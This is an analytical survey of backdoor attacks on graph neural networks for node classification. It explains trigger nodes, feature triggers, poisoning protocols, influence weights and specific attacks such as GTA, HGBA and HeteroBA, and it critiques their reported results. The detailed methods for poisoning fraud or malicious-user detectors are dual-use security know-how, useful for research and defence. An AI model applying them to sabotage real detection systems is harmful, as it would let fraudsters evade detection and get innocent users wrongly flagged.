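# Trigger nodes and feature triggers: backdoor attacks on node classification in graph neural networks

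## Node classification on graphs and the idea of a backdoor

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about an item from the item's own properties and from the items it links to. One common task is node classification, such as sorting the papers in a citation network by topic or flagging malicious users of a social network. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a few doctored examples to the training data. The trained model then behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. On a graph, the trigger can be a trigger node (a new node, alone or in a small group, that the attacker attaches to the target node) or a feature trigger (a change to some of the target node's own features).

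### Graphs, labels and unseen nodes

An attributed graph has a set of nodes $V$, a set of edges $E$ that link pairs of nodes, and a feature vector $x_v$ for each node $v$. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers if one cites the other, and the features might record which words each paper contains. The feature vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$. The edges define the adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{uv} = 1$ if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and $A_{uv} = 0$ otherwise.

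In node classification, a model is given the class, or label, of some nodes and predicts the labels of others. The labeled share can be tiny. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labeled nodes per class, which came to 60 of the 19,717 nodes in the Pubmed citation network. The unlabeled nodes still help because the model can use their features and links.

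In Kipf and Welling's experiments, the test nodes are in the graph during training with their labels hidden, which is called the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent from the training graph, so the model has to learn rules that generalize to unseen nodes. GraphSAGE, the architecture from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), was designed for this setting. Research on node-level backdoors mostly uses the inductive setting too, because in practice a trained model has to label new nodes. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the example of TikTok, where new users keep joining, in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. The attacker therefore has to poison the training data without having seen the eventual targets.

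### The graph convolutional layer

The usual reference architecture is Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN). It works in layers. Let $H$ be a matrix with one row per node, which at the start is just the features, $H = X$. One layer computes

$$H' = \sigma(SHW), \qquad S = D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ adds a link from every node to itself, so that the node's own row is included when rows are combined. Multiplying by $S$ then replaces each row with a weighted sum of that row and the rows of the node's neighbors. The weights come from $D$, a diagonal matrix of each node's number of links, including the self-link. In the sum for node $v$, neighbor $u$ has weight $1/\sqrt{D_{uu}D_{vv}}$. Suppose $v$ has three neighbors, so $D_{vv} = 4$. Its own row gets weight 1/4. A neighbor with no other links gets $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 4}$, about 0.35, while a neighbor with 99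 links to other nodes gets $1/\sqrt{100 \cdot 4} = 0.05$. The layer then multiplies by $W$, a matrix of trainable weights that all nodes share, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. In the last layer, a softmax function replaces $\sigma$ and turns each row into probabilities over the classes.

Training sets only $W$. $S$ comes directly from the graph, so anyone who can add an edge can change what the model computes without modifying the model.

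One layer brings in a node's direct neighbors. A second layer also brings in the neighbors' neighbors, because the rows it mixes already contain them, and a network with $L$ layers draws on nodes up to $L$ hops away. These make up the original node's receptive field, which some papers call the computation graph. In the two-layer GCN that most experiments use, changing the features of a node three hops away cannot alter the prediction. Within the receptive field, some nodes affect the prediction much more than others, and the influence weights that measure this depend on the degrees (numbers of links) of the nodes along the path. GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbor, combine neighbors by different rules but also pass information along edges one hop per layer.

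Mixing in the neighbors helps when neighbors resemble each other, a tendency called homophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines the edge homophily ratio as the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same class. *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021) gives 0.81 for the citation network Cora, 0.80 for Pubmed and 0.66 for the much larger OGB-arxiv. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen, 2026) uses a measure that ignores classes, the cosine similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbors. By that measure the order is reversed, with clean nodes averaging 0.18 on Cora, 0.26 on Pubmed and 0.83 on OGB-arxiv. A trigger can therefore be consistent with homophily by one measure but not the other.

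### The two aims of a backdoor

The attacker picks a target class $y_t$ and wants two things from the finished model $f$. Write $v \oplus g$ for node $v$ carrying trigger $g$, and $f_0$ for the model that would have come out of clean training. Then the aims are

$$f(v \oplus g) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(v) = f_0(v).$$

The attacker wants the model to assign triggered nodes to the target class and clean nodes to whatever class they would have got anyway. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, state a similar goal for whole graphs as a pair of equations. Keeping the predictions on clean nodes unchanged helps conceal the attack. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a defender who sees poor accuracy on clean validation data may never deploy the model.

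To get there by poisoning, the attacker attaches triggers to a small set $V_P$ of training nodes, the poisoned nodes, and labels them with the target class. Whoever trains the model on this graph then minimizes

$$\sum_{v \in V_L} \ell(f(v), y_v) \;+\; \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell(f(v \oplus g_v), y_t),$$

where $V_L$ is the set of honestly labeled nodes and $\ell$ is the classification loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. To the victim the second sum looks like a few more labeled examples. Fitting them teaches the model that the trigger goes with the target class.

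Zhang, Jia and colleagues measured how much triggers in the training graphs and triggers in the test graphs each contribute to a backdoor attack on a model that classifies whole graphs. On a dataset built from Twitter accounts labeled fake or genuine, the model put 19% of the non-target test graphs into the target class when there were no triggers. Triggers in the training graphs alone raised this to 28%, triggers in the test graphs alone raised it to 24%, and triggers in both raised it to 82%. A backdoor should produce this pattern, but the pattern was less clear on COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations, where triggers in the test graphs alone already gave 52%, against 75% for the full attack. An attack that changes only the input at test time is an evasion attack, so part of the backdoor's apparent success on COLLAB may be evasion.

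Backdoors on graphs can be graph-level, edge-level or node-level, depending on whether the model classifies whole graphs, predicts links or classifies nodes. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, consider node-level backdoors especially worrying in deployments such as social networks, because a small local attachment leaves the rest of the graph looking the same.

### Attacking a node without touching it

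An image classifier labels each image separately, so an attacker who wants to change its prediction for a particular image at test time has to alter that image. Nodes in a graph are not independent in this way, because the GCN layer computes each node's output partly from its neighbors' features. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for one node by altering others. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) distinguishes the nodes an attacker wants misclassified from the nodes the attacker can manipulate, and the two sets need not overlap. In its example, a fraudster hijacks some accounts and alters them so that the model misclassifies another account that the fraudster does not control.

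Trigger nodes exploit the same property of graphs as the attacks by Zügner and colleagues, which did not plant backdoors. Adding trigger nodes is also easier than hijacking existing ones. Dai and colleagues argue that editing existing accounts is impractical because other people own them, whereas anyone can open new accounts and link them to someone else's.

Unnoticeable tampering is also harder to define for graphs than for images. Capping the change per pixel hides an attack on an image reasonably well, and a person can look at the result. Zügner and colleagues note that neither check works for graphs, because edges and many features are discrete and can't be changed very slightly, and nobody can inspect a large graph by eye. An unnoticeable trigger can therefore only mean one that passes a specified test, and researchers disagree about which test matters.

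### What the attacker knows and can do

In the standard threat model, which Pan and Chen call gray-box, the attacker has the training data but does not know the architecture or parameters of the victim's network. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model, typically a two-layer GCN, and hopes that triggers that fool the surrogate will also fool the victim's network. Before the victim's network is trained, the attacker may attach triggers to some nodes and label those nodes with the target class. At test time, the attacker may attach triggers to the target nodes, whose predictions the attack is meant to change. The attack budget limits the number of poisoned nodes and the size of each trigger.

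Dai and colleagues give the example of a social network that trains a model to detect malicious users. Many of the labels come from user reports. An attacker links a few fake accounts to some ordinary users and reports those users as malicious. The model learns to associate links to such accounts with malicious users. The attacker can then get a new user flagged by linking similar fake accounts to them, without the user doing anything.

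This scenario assumes that the platform lets strangers create links and that the attacker can see the whole training graph, which is a strong assumption for a private company's data. A feature trigger instead requires the ability to edit the target's own features, which fits an attacker who wants to disguise their own account. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, describe a similar motive in transaction networks, where a criminal could use the trigger for a backdoor in a fraud detector to hide illegal behavior.

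### SBA and GTA, the two reference attacks

Nearly every later paper compares itself with two attacks that appeared in June 2020. Each team described its own as the first backdoor attack on GNNs.

SBA is the subgraph-based attack of Zhang, Jia and colleagues. In the original version, the attacker picks some nodes of a graph at random and replaces the edges among them with a fixed pattern, which is generated randomly by giving each pair of nodes the same probability of an edge. This version does not target single nodes. Dai and colleagues describe the adaptation used in node-classification experiments, in which the attacker attaches one fixed group of new nodes to every poisoned node and every target node. In the variant SBA-Samp, the new nodes copy their features from randomly sampled real nodes. In SBA-Gen, the features come from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the real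 nodes' features.

GTA, the graph trojaning attack of Xi, Pang and colleagues, trains a small neural network to generate its triggers. This trigger generator takes in the part of the graph under attack and outputs the edges and features of a trigger made for that part. Training alternates between the GNN, which must keep its normal behavior on clean inputs, and the generator, which must push triggered inputs toward the target class. In the original tests on node classification, these tailored triggers worked better than a single trigger optimized for all places. They succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 68.6%, on a network of Bitcoin transactions, and 69.1%, compared with 59.6%, on a network of Facebook pages.

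The original GTA also differs from the version used in later comparisons. Xi and colleagues assumed an attacker who publishes a tampered pre-trained model for others to reuse. Their node-level attack replaces an existing piece of the graph and targets all unlabeled nodes within $K$ hops of it, where $K$ is the number of layers, because the trigger is outside the receptive field of more distant nodes and cannot affect them. The later version poisons randomly chosen training nodes and attaches a generated trigger to each target, with no constraint on how conspicuous the trigger is. In Dai and colleagues' tests without any defense, this version reached 90% on Cora and 89% on the image network Flickr, while SBA-Samp reached 35% and 0%, and SBA-Gen reached 43% and 0%.

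### Datasets and measures

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets, which Yang and colleagues were still using in 2026. The table shows the accuracies Dai and colleagues measured on clean graphs, averaged over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 83.1% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 84.9% |
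| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 | 46.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 65.5% |

Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv are citation networks. Cora's classes are seven subfields of AI, according to *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020). Flickr comes from *GraphSAINT* (2019). Its nodes are photos, its features record words that go with each photo, and an edge connects two photos that share something, such as a location, gallery or commenter.

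Kipf and Welling give Cora 1,433 features, while Dai and colleagues and Zhang and Dai both give 1,443, presumably an error that carried over. *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (2022) lists 449,878 edges for Flickr, exactly half the usual count, which seems to include every link once in each direction. A clean model classifies fewer than half of Flickr's nodes correctly, so "behaves normally on clean nodes" is a weaker claim there than on Cora.

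Each of the backdoor's two aims has its own score. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{v \in V_T : f(v \oplus g_v) = y_t\}|}{|V_T|},$$

with $V_T$ the set of target nodes. Papers differ on whether $V_T$ may include nodes that belong to the target class anyway. Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. It means little alone and has to stand next to the accuracy of a model trained on the clean graph.

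Dai and colleagues set the protocol that others have largely followed. They remove 20% of the nodes before training, attach triggers to half of these to compute the ASR, and keep the other half clean to measure clean accuracy. The remaining 80% form the training graph that the attacker poisons. Triggers have at most three nodes. The number of poisoned nodes is 10 on Cora, 40 on Pubmed, 80 on Flickr and 160 on OGB-arxiv. Zhang and Dai kept the numbers for Cora and Pubmed but raised Flickr to 160 and OGB-arxiv to 565. Yang and colleagues also used these larger numbers, so an ASR on Flickr or OGB-arxiv needs to be reported with the number of poisoned nodes.

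## How far a trigger reaches: degree, hops and the receptive field

The effect of a trigger node's features on the target depends on the degrees of the nodes along the paths between them, the distance in hops and the number of layers. If we ignore the nonlinear function between the layers of a two-layer GCN, one number per pair of nodes captures all three factors.

### The influence weight

Without the nonlinearity, the two layers compute $S(SXW_1)W_2 = S^2XW$, with $W = W_1W_2$. Before the softmax, the output for node $v$ is

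$$z_v = \sum_u [S^2]_{vu}\, x_u W, \qquad [S^2]_{vu} = \sum_k S_{vk}S_{ku}.$$

The influence weight of $u$ on $v$ is $[S^2]_{vu}$, the factor that multiplies $u$'s features in $v$'s output. The second formula sums over all two-step walks from $v$ to $u$, and a walk may stay at the same node for one step because every node has a self-link.

Suppose the target $v$ has $d$ neighbors and the attacker attaches a trigger node $u$ with no other links. Counting self-links, $D_{vv} = d+2$ and $D_{uu} = 2$. One walk stays at $v$ and then crosses to $u$. The other crosses first and then stays at $u$. Together they give

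$$[S^2]_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(d+2)}}\left(\frac{1}{d+2}+\frac{1}{2}\right),$$

which is 0.265 for $d=2$ and 0.082 for $d=20$. For large $d$ the weight shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a target with ten times as many neighbors gives the trigger about a third of the weight.

These weights are high compared with those of real nodes. In a long ring, where every node has two neighbors, each neighbor of the target has weight 0.222 before the attack. Attaching the trigger raises the target's degree and lowers this to 0.168, well below the trigger's 0.265. The GCN's normalization gives more weight to nodes with few links, and a newly created account usually has few.

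The attacker can also attach the trigger to a neighbor $w$ of the target. If $w$ has $d_w$ neighbors before the attack, the only two-step walk runs through $w$, and the weight is

$$[S^2]_{vu} = \frac{1}{(d_w+2)\sqrt{2(d+1)}}.$$

This weight is 0.102 when both $v$ and $w$ have two neighbors. It falls to 0.019 when $d_w = 20$ and $d = 2$, so a trigger has less influence through a well-connected intermediary.

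At three hops, the trigger's weight on the target is zero, with or without the nonlinearity, because no two-step walk reaches that far. The extra link can still have a small effect, since it raises the degree of a node inside the receptive field. On the ring, this lowers that node's weight on the target from 0.111 to 0.096. But the attacker cannot control this effect through the trigger's features.

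The same calculation works for other depths, with $S^L$ in place of $S^2$ for $L$ layers. On the ring it gives the following weights.

| Distance from trigger to target | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.258 |
| 2 hops | 0 | 0.102 | 0.111 |
| 3 hops | 0 | 0 | 0.034 |

A deeper network lets a trigger act from further away, but each extra hop costs more than half of the weight.

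Triggers often have up to three nodes, and the number of links to the target matters more than the number of nodes. The example is again a two-layer network and a target with two neighbors. If the attacker links three trigger nodes to one another but only one of them to the target, their weights add up to 0.269, hardly more than for a single trigger node. If all three are linked to the target and not to each other, the total is 0.577. Sharing a trigger node among many targets reduces its weight on each one. A trigger node with 100 links has a weight of only 0.013 on a target that has two other neighbors.

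The effect of a feature trigger depends on the node's weight on itself. In a regular graph, where every node has degree $d$, all nonzero entries of $S$ are $1/(d+1)$. Each node has $d+1$ two-step walks back to itself, so its weight on itself is $(d+1)/(d+1)^2 = 1/(d+1)$. This is 0.333 for $d=2$ and 0.048 for $d=20$. A node's own features therefore outweigh an attached trigger node only when the node has fewer than about five neighbors. An attacker who wants to change the prediction for a highly connected account may do better by attaching a new node to it than by editing the account's own features.

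### Large features can make up for a small weight

The influence weight is only one factor in the effect. Let $w_t$ and $w_c$ be the columns of $W$ for the target class and some other class $c$. The trigger changes the target class's lead over $c$ by

$$[S^2]_{vu}\; x_u(w_t - w_c),$$

leaving aside the smaller changes it makes to other nodes' weights. To win, this has to exceed the lead that $c$ gets from the rest of the receptive field. Doubling the trigger's features doubles the effect. A trigger on a target with 20 neighbors can match one on a target with two neighbors if its features are 3.2 times as large, and a trigger two hops away on the ring needs features 2.6 times as large as one directly attached. Where features only record whether a word is present, the attacker cannot enlarge a feature but can switch on more of them. Any limit on feature size, such as a requirement to resemble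 normal nodes, is therefore also a limit on reach.

An attacker can also compensate for a small weight by poisoning the training data. Training on poisoned nodes changes $W$, and the model may learn to respond strongly enough to the trigger's features. If the weight is zero, neither large features nor a strong learned response helps.

### Highly connected targets are harder to change

Holding $W$ fixed helps isolate the effect of degree. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2022) does this by leaving a trained two-layer GCN unchanged and designing a trigger node for it, though this may not count as a backdoor. The trigger is a single node whose features all start at zero, and the attacker may switch on $q$ of them. One method picks the $q$ features that most favor the target class in the linearized network. Because the influence weight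 is positive, it affects how many features the attacker needs but not which ones are best.

They split the nodes of each graph into four equal groups by degree and recorded the smallest $q$ that changed each node's prediction to the target class. The average of these values was higher in the higher-degree groups, which agrees with the formula and with what Zügner and colleagues found for attacks without backdoors. Dilution may not be the only reason, though, because a node with many neighbors of its own class may also start with a larger lead for the correct class. The trigger would then need more features even at the same weight.

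Average degree is a poor guide to which graphs are harder to attack. The node and edge counts give an average of about 63 neighbors per node in their version of Flickr and about four in Cora. (This Flickr has 7,575 nodes and is not the larger dataset described earlier.) With 50 features, their strongest method succeeded on 90% to 97% of Flickr nodes, depending on the target class, and on 68% to 97% of Cora nodes, although degree alone would make Flickr much harder to attack. BlogCatalog, a social network, has about 66 neighbors per node, close to Flickr's average, but the method needed 200 features to reach 83% to 95%.

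How strongly single features point to a class evidently matters a great deal. On Pubmed, one feature was enough for 71% to 89% of nodes. One possible reason is that Pubmed's original features are fractional word weights, so a trigger feature set to 1 would be unusually large. Its size would then make up for low weight, but the experiment was not designed to show this.

Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest raising the degree of vulnerable nodes as a defense. Under the formula, halving a trigger's weight takes about six extra links for a target that starts with two neighbors, but about 56 for one that starts with 20. The extra links also bring in other nodes' features, so a defender would have to choose them carefully to avoid harming ordinary predictions.

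### Extra links to the target's neighbors

To test whether more links help the attacker, the same team attached the trigger node either to the target alone or to the target and its neighbors. The table shows the success rates averaged over six target classes.

| Dataset | Target only | Target and neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog | 81.8% | 97.3% |
| Cora | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| Flickr | 83.2% | 94.9% |

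Success rose for every class on every dataset. For the fourth class on Cora, for example, it went from 60.08% to 86.93%.

Chen, Peng and colleagues conclude that a trigger can succeed without a direct link to the target. That may well be true, given the weight of 0.102 at two hops. But their table has no condition in which the trigger is attached only to the target's neighbors, so it doesn't measure how well purely indirect attachment works.

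The proposed explanation for the gain is that the trigger's features also reach the target through its neighbors. In simple cases the influence weight does not support this, because the extra links lower it. Each one adds a route to the target but also raises the degree of the trigger node and of the neighbor, which weakens every route. If the target and its neighbors all have degree $d$ and the neighbors are not linked to one another, linking the trigger to all of them gives a weight of $1/(d+2)$. That is 0.25 for $d=2$ and 0.045 for $d=20$, compared with 0.265 and 0.082 for the direct link alone.

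On the ring, the extra links weaken the honest nodes even more than they weaken the trigger, so the trigger's share of the total weight rises slightly, from 23% to 25%. At $d=20$ its share falls. So something else must contribute to the gains on the denser graphs, perhaps the nonlinearity or the uneven degrees of real networks.

### When the trigger works through other kinds of nodes

Distance matters more in heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes or edges. In the ACM dataset, for example, the nodes include computer science papers, authors and subjects, and the task is to classify the papers. Two papers that share an author are two hops apart. This connection follows a metapath, a fixed sequence of node types, which here is paper-author-paper.

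Networks for heterogeneous graphs differ in what counts as a hop. The heterogeneous graph attention network (HAN) treats the two ends of a metapath as neighbors and, in its standard form, ignores the features of the nodes in between. A single HAN layer can therefore carry features across two or even four edges, so the receptive field depends on the metapaths as well as the number of layers.

*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HGBA, the attack that relies most on distance. The attacker picks one existing node as the trigger and one metapath, then gives each poisoned node a single new edge that completes this metapath to the trigger, without adding any nodes to the training graph. On ACM, a poisoned paper could get a link to an author of the trigger paper, putting the trigger two hops away. On DBLP, where the task is to classify authors, the path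 is author-paper-conference-paper-author, and the trigger is four hops away. On the film dataset IMDB, the path is movie-director-movie.

To change the prediction for their own node at test time, attackers link it to an intermediate node already connected to the trigger. To attack someone else's node, they copy the trigger node and connect the copy to the target along the metapath.

With a budget of 1% of the nodes and edges in the training set, both versions succeeded 100% of the time against HAN on ACM and DBLP. On IMDB they reached 83.1% and 91.0%. The other five networks had two layers each, and the attacks' success rates against them ranged from 40.0% to 100%.

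HGBA's success rate of more than 99% against RGCN on DBLP is puzzling. RGCN, a relational version of the GCN, normally passes features along one original edge per layer, so with two layers it should not receive anything from a trigger author four hops away. Either the RGCN in this test worked on a graph in which metapaths had been turned into edges, or it learned to recognize the nearer nodes on the path. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, so they do not show that a trigger can act from outside the receptive field.

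HGBA's headline averages do not match its results for individual networks. On IMDB, the reported average for attackers who target their own node is 83.4%, but the six individual results average 67.2%. For the copied trigger, the reported average is 88.9% and the individual results average 85.1%. The averages on ACM and DBLP also differ, by at most about four points in either direction. For most of the competing attacks, the two sets of figures agree. Going by the individual results, SBA-Gen did better on IMDB than either version of HGBA, with 89.8%.

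Chen, Li and colleagues choose the node with the lowest betweenness centrality as the trigger, meaning one that lies on few of the shortest paths between other nodes. They argue that a node at the edge of the graph gives a clearer signal. A similar argument follows from the influence weight, since a node with few links is less diluted. In their own comparison, however, some highly central nodes worked almost as well on ACM and DBLP, and the choice made little difference on IMDB. A shared trigger also gains a link to every poisoned node, so it may not stay peripheral.

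*HeteroBA* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) injects a new trigger node for each target node and links the two directly. The trigger belongs to a type that normally neighbors the target, such as an author when the target is a paper. It is also linked to auxiliary nodes, which are existing nodes two hops from members of the target class. These links bring nodes associated with the target class into the target node's receptive field. The attack is not purely indirect, because the trigger is one hop from the target node.

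The attacker ranks the possible auxiliary nodes with a surrogate model. One version ranks them by how much attention the surrogate assigns to them along paths to the target class, and the other by how similar their internal representations are to those of the other candidates. The attacker gives the trigger as many links as nodes of its type have on average, and draws its features at random from the distribution of real nodes' features.

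*HeteroHBA*, a follow-up by Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), tailors the trigger to each target. It first ranks auxiliary nodes by saliency, a measure of how sensitive a surrogate model's predictions are to each node. A trained generator then uses the target's features to produce the trigger's features and its links to the highest-ranked nodes. A variant links the target to existing nodes instead of injecting a trigger node.

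Both papers tested HAN and two networks that pass features along the original edges, HGT with eight layers and SimpleHGN with four. The table gives success rates averaged over ACM, DBLP and IMDB, with three target classes in each. HeteroBA's trigger nodes are authors in ACM, papers in DBLP and directors in IMDB.

| Attack | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeteroBA, auxiliary nodes chosen by similarity | 89.5% | 91.3% | 95.3% |
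| HeteroBA, auxiliary nodes chosen by attention | 72.0% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| HeteroBA, random auxiliary nodes | 52.0% | 85.3% | 84.3% |
| HeteroHBA | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| HeteroHBA variant without an injected node | 48.4% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| HGBA, as retested by Gao and colleagues | 16.1% | 68.6% | 67.3% |

Random auxiliary nodes hurt the attack much more on HAN than on HGT and SimpleHGN. This makes sense if HAN ignores the features of nodes in the middle of a metapath. The trigger's features would then never reach the target, and the attack would depend entirely on which real nodes the trigger connects. HGT and SimpleHGN also pass the trigger's features to the target, so the attack can still work when the auxiliary nodes are random.

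The variant without an injected node shows a similar gap. An existing author comes with a fixed set of papers, while the attacker can choose which papers to link to a new author. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the features of existing nodes, which the attacker cannot control. But a new trigger node is not always necessary, since the variant did slightly better than the full attack against HGT on ACM and DBLP.

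When the trigger on ACM is a research field instead of an author, Gao and Zhao's attack succeeds 86.5% of the time on average with random links, compared with 82.6% for links chosen by attention and 67.6% for links chosen by similarity. This contradicts their statement that random links consistently reduce success. A field is typically linked to dozens of papers, so a trigger of this type gets dozens of auxiliary links. With so many, it may matter less which ones the attacker picks.

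One set of results for HeteroHBA looks unreliable. For SimpleHGN on IMDB, the attack reportedly succeeds 100% of the time and also raises clean accuracy, by 24.7 points for one target class. The clean model's reported accuracy is 79.1%, so that gain would put the backdoored model at 103.8%. The comparison must involve a different clean model or an error.

The table's scores for HGBA are much lower than its original results. For HAN on ACM with the first class as the target, Gao and colleagues measured a success rate of 3.5%, compared with 100% in the original paper. The two tests used different versions of ACM and defined the attack budget differently. In the retest, HGBA's results also varied widely between runs. HGBA may be sensitive to such details because it depends on one existing node and one path, but neither paper isolates the cause.

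### Does success fall with distance?

None of these four papers varies only the distance between trigger and target, and none compares the same network at different depths. Comparing HAN, SimpleHGN and HGT cannot isolate the effect of depth, because these architectures differ in much more than the number of layers.

HGBA's comparison of metapaths is the closest thing to a test of distance. On DBLP, the attack worked better along the four-hop path through conferences than along the two-hop path that connects co-authors, the opposite of what distance alone would suggest. But the longer path is also far more useful for the classification task. Networks trained on it reached a micro-F1 (here equivalent to accuracy) of 90.9%, compared with 79.1% for the co-author path. And in a network that turns each metapath into an edge, both triggers are the same distance from the target node. The result suggests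 that how heavily a model relies on a connection matters more than how many edges the connection has in the original graph.

Chen, Li and colleagues measured how attacks designed for ordinary graphs perform on heterogeneous ones. To make the triggers fit, they inserted extra nodes between the trigger nodes, which lengthened the paths and used some of the budget. With a 1% budget, five attacks averaged 66.1% on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr but 43.8% on ACM, DBLP and IMDB. With a 10% budget, the averages were 92.7% and 61.2%. The longer paths may explain part of the gap, but the datasets and most of the networks also differed.

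*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that learns a series of tasks, where the attacker can poison only the first. To help the backdoor survive later training, the attack trains the trigger so that the change it causes in the network's internal representations stays steady from one message-passing step to the next.

A simple, direct test would be to attach the same trigger, with the same number of features, one, two and three hops from the target, and repeat this for networks with one, two and three layers. The attack's success rate should fall to about the rate without a trigger wherever the distance exceeds the number of layers. How quickly it falls within the receptive field is harder to predict, because training can make up for a small weight.

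### Effects on other nodes

A trigger attached to one node can also affect that node's neighbors in a two-layer GCN, because it is two hops from each of them. On the ring, its weight on each neighbor is 0.102, or 38% of its weight on the target. If the target and its neighbors have 20 neighbors each, the weight on each of the target's neighbors is 0.007, but there are 20 of them. An attacker targeting one account may therefore also change the predictions for accounts around it, which could help a defender notice the attack.

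Triggers can also affect one another's targets. Chen, Li and colleagues varied the share of test nodes that carried triggers at the same time, from a single node to all of them. The success rate rose with the share in some cases and fell in others. They suggest that nearby triggers sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes send conflicting signals, so they attach only one trigger at a time when they measure success.

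HeteroBA creates further connections of this kind. The highest-ranked auxiliary nodes are the same for every trigger, so two targets can be just four hops apart, connected through their triggers and a shared auxiliary node. A two-layer network that follows the original edges would not pass information that far, but a four-layer SimpleHGN or an eight-layer HGT could. Some of HeteroBA's success against these networks may therefore come from many triggers acting together.

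Accuracy on nodes without triggers (clean accuracy) usually changed little, but HAN's fell by 14.2 points for one target class on ACM when the triggers were research fields with links chosen by attention. These triggers had so many links that they brought many papers within reach of each other, which may have caused the drop. Training on the poisoned labels could also have caused it, and clean accuracy alone is not enough to tell which did.

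## Injected nodes that fool an untouched model: backdoor or ordinary attack?

Chen, Peng and colleagues call their single trigger node a "neighboring backdoor", although the attacker only reads the weights of a trained GCN and changes neither the model nor its training data. The name could mislead a defender into searching the training graph for poisoned nodes when it contains none.

### Reading the trigger off the weights

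Their main method, the linear graph convolution backdoor (LGCB), uses the same linearized network as the influence weight, in which the layers' weights collapse into one matrix $W$. This matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each class. Each entry is the amount by which switching on a feature raises the score of a class, before the influence weight scales it. With $w_c$ for the column of class $c$ and $t$ for the target class, LGCB computes

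$$\delta_t = \sum_c (w_c - w_t),$$

which gives one number per feature. A very negative number means that the feature favors $t$ over the other classes taken together. The attacker switches on the $q$ features with the smallest values.

Take a model with three classes, $t$, $a$ and $b$, and four features.

| Feature | Weight for $t$ | Weight for $a$ | Weight for $b$ | $\delta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
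| f1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| f2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| f4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −3 |

For f1, the sum is (0 − 2) + (−1 − 2) = −5. With $q=2$, LGCB switches on f1 and f4. Although f4 has the highest weight for $t$, it ranks behind f1 because it also raises the score for $b$. The two features' weights add up to 5 for $t$ and 1 for each other class. On a target with two neighbors, where the influence weight is 0.265, they raise the lead of $t$ over both other classes by 4 × 0.265 = 1.06.

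$\delta_t$ doesn't depend on the target node, so the attacker can calculate it once and use it as a trigger for every node in the graph. The attacker doesn't need to see the graph.

Summing the margins is flawed, however, because a large win over one class can outweigh a loss to another. Suppose $q=1$ and the attacker can choose between a feature with weights (1, 2, −5) and one with weights (1, 0, 0). Their $\delta_t$ values are −5 and −2, so LGCB picks the first, even though it raises the score of $a$ more than the score of $t$. If the classes start with equal scores, the model then predicts $a$, whereas the second feature would make it predict $t$.

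Chen, Peng and colleagues define success as $t$ beating every other class, but the sum they minimize doesn't guarantee it. With two classes, there is only one margin, so the problem disappears. With more classes, the attacker could maximize the smallest margin instead, but the best features would then depend on which classes the target node already favors, so a single trigger would no longer serve all nodes.

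### Searching with gradients

The same paper adapts three existing attacks that keep the nonlinearity. These attacks attach one empty trigger to each training node and use gradients, which measure how a small change in each trigger feature would change a loss.

GB-FGSM switches on the most promising feature, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the budget runs out. GB-PGD lets the features take fractional values and improves them over 100 steps. It then uses these values as probabilities to draw 20 binary versions and keeps the best one within the budget. GB-IG averages the gradients along a path from an empty trigger to one with every feature switched on, then picks the top $q$ features all at once.

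The table shows success rates averaged over the possible target classes, for an attacker who knows the model's weights.

| Method | Cora, $q=50$ | Cora, $q=100$ | Cora, $q=200$ | Pubmed, $q=1$ | Pubmed, $q=10$ | Pubmed, $q=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGCB | 86.0% | 95.9% | 98.4% | 82.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| GB-FGSM | 87.1% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 81.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
| GB-PGD | 87.1% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 81.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
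| GB-IG | 84.7% | 94.3% | 95.7% | 78.3% | 99.0% | 100% |

LGCB loses about one point at most by ignoring the nonlinearity, and the flaw in its objective evidently does little harm on these datasets. LGCB is also much faster. On Flickr with 200 features, its listed runtime is 0.001, presumably in seconds, compared with 11.79 for GB-FGSM.

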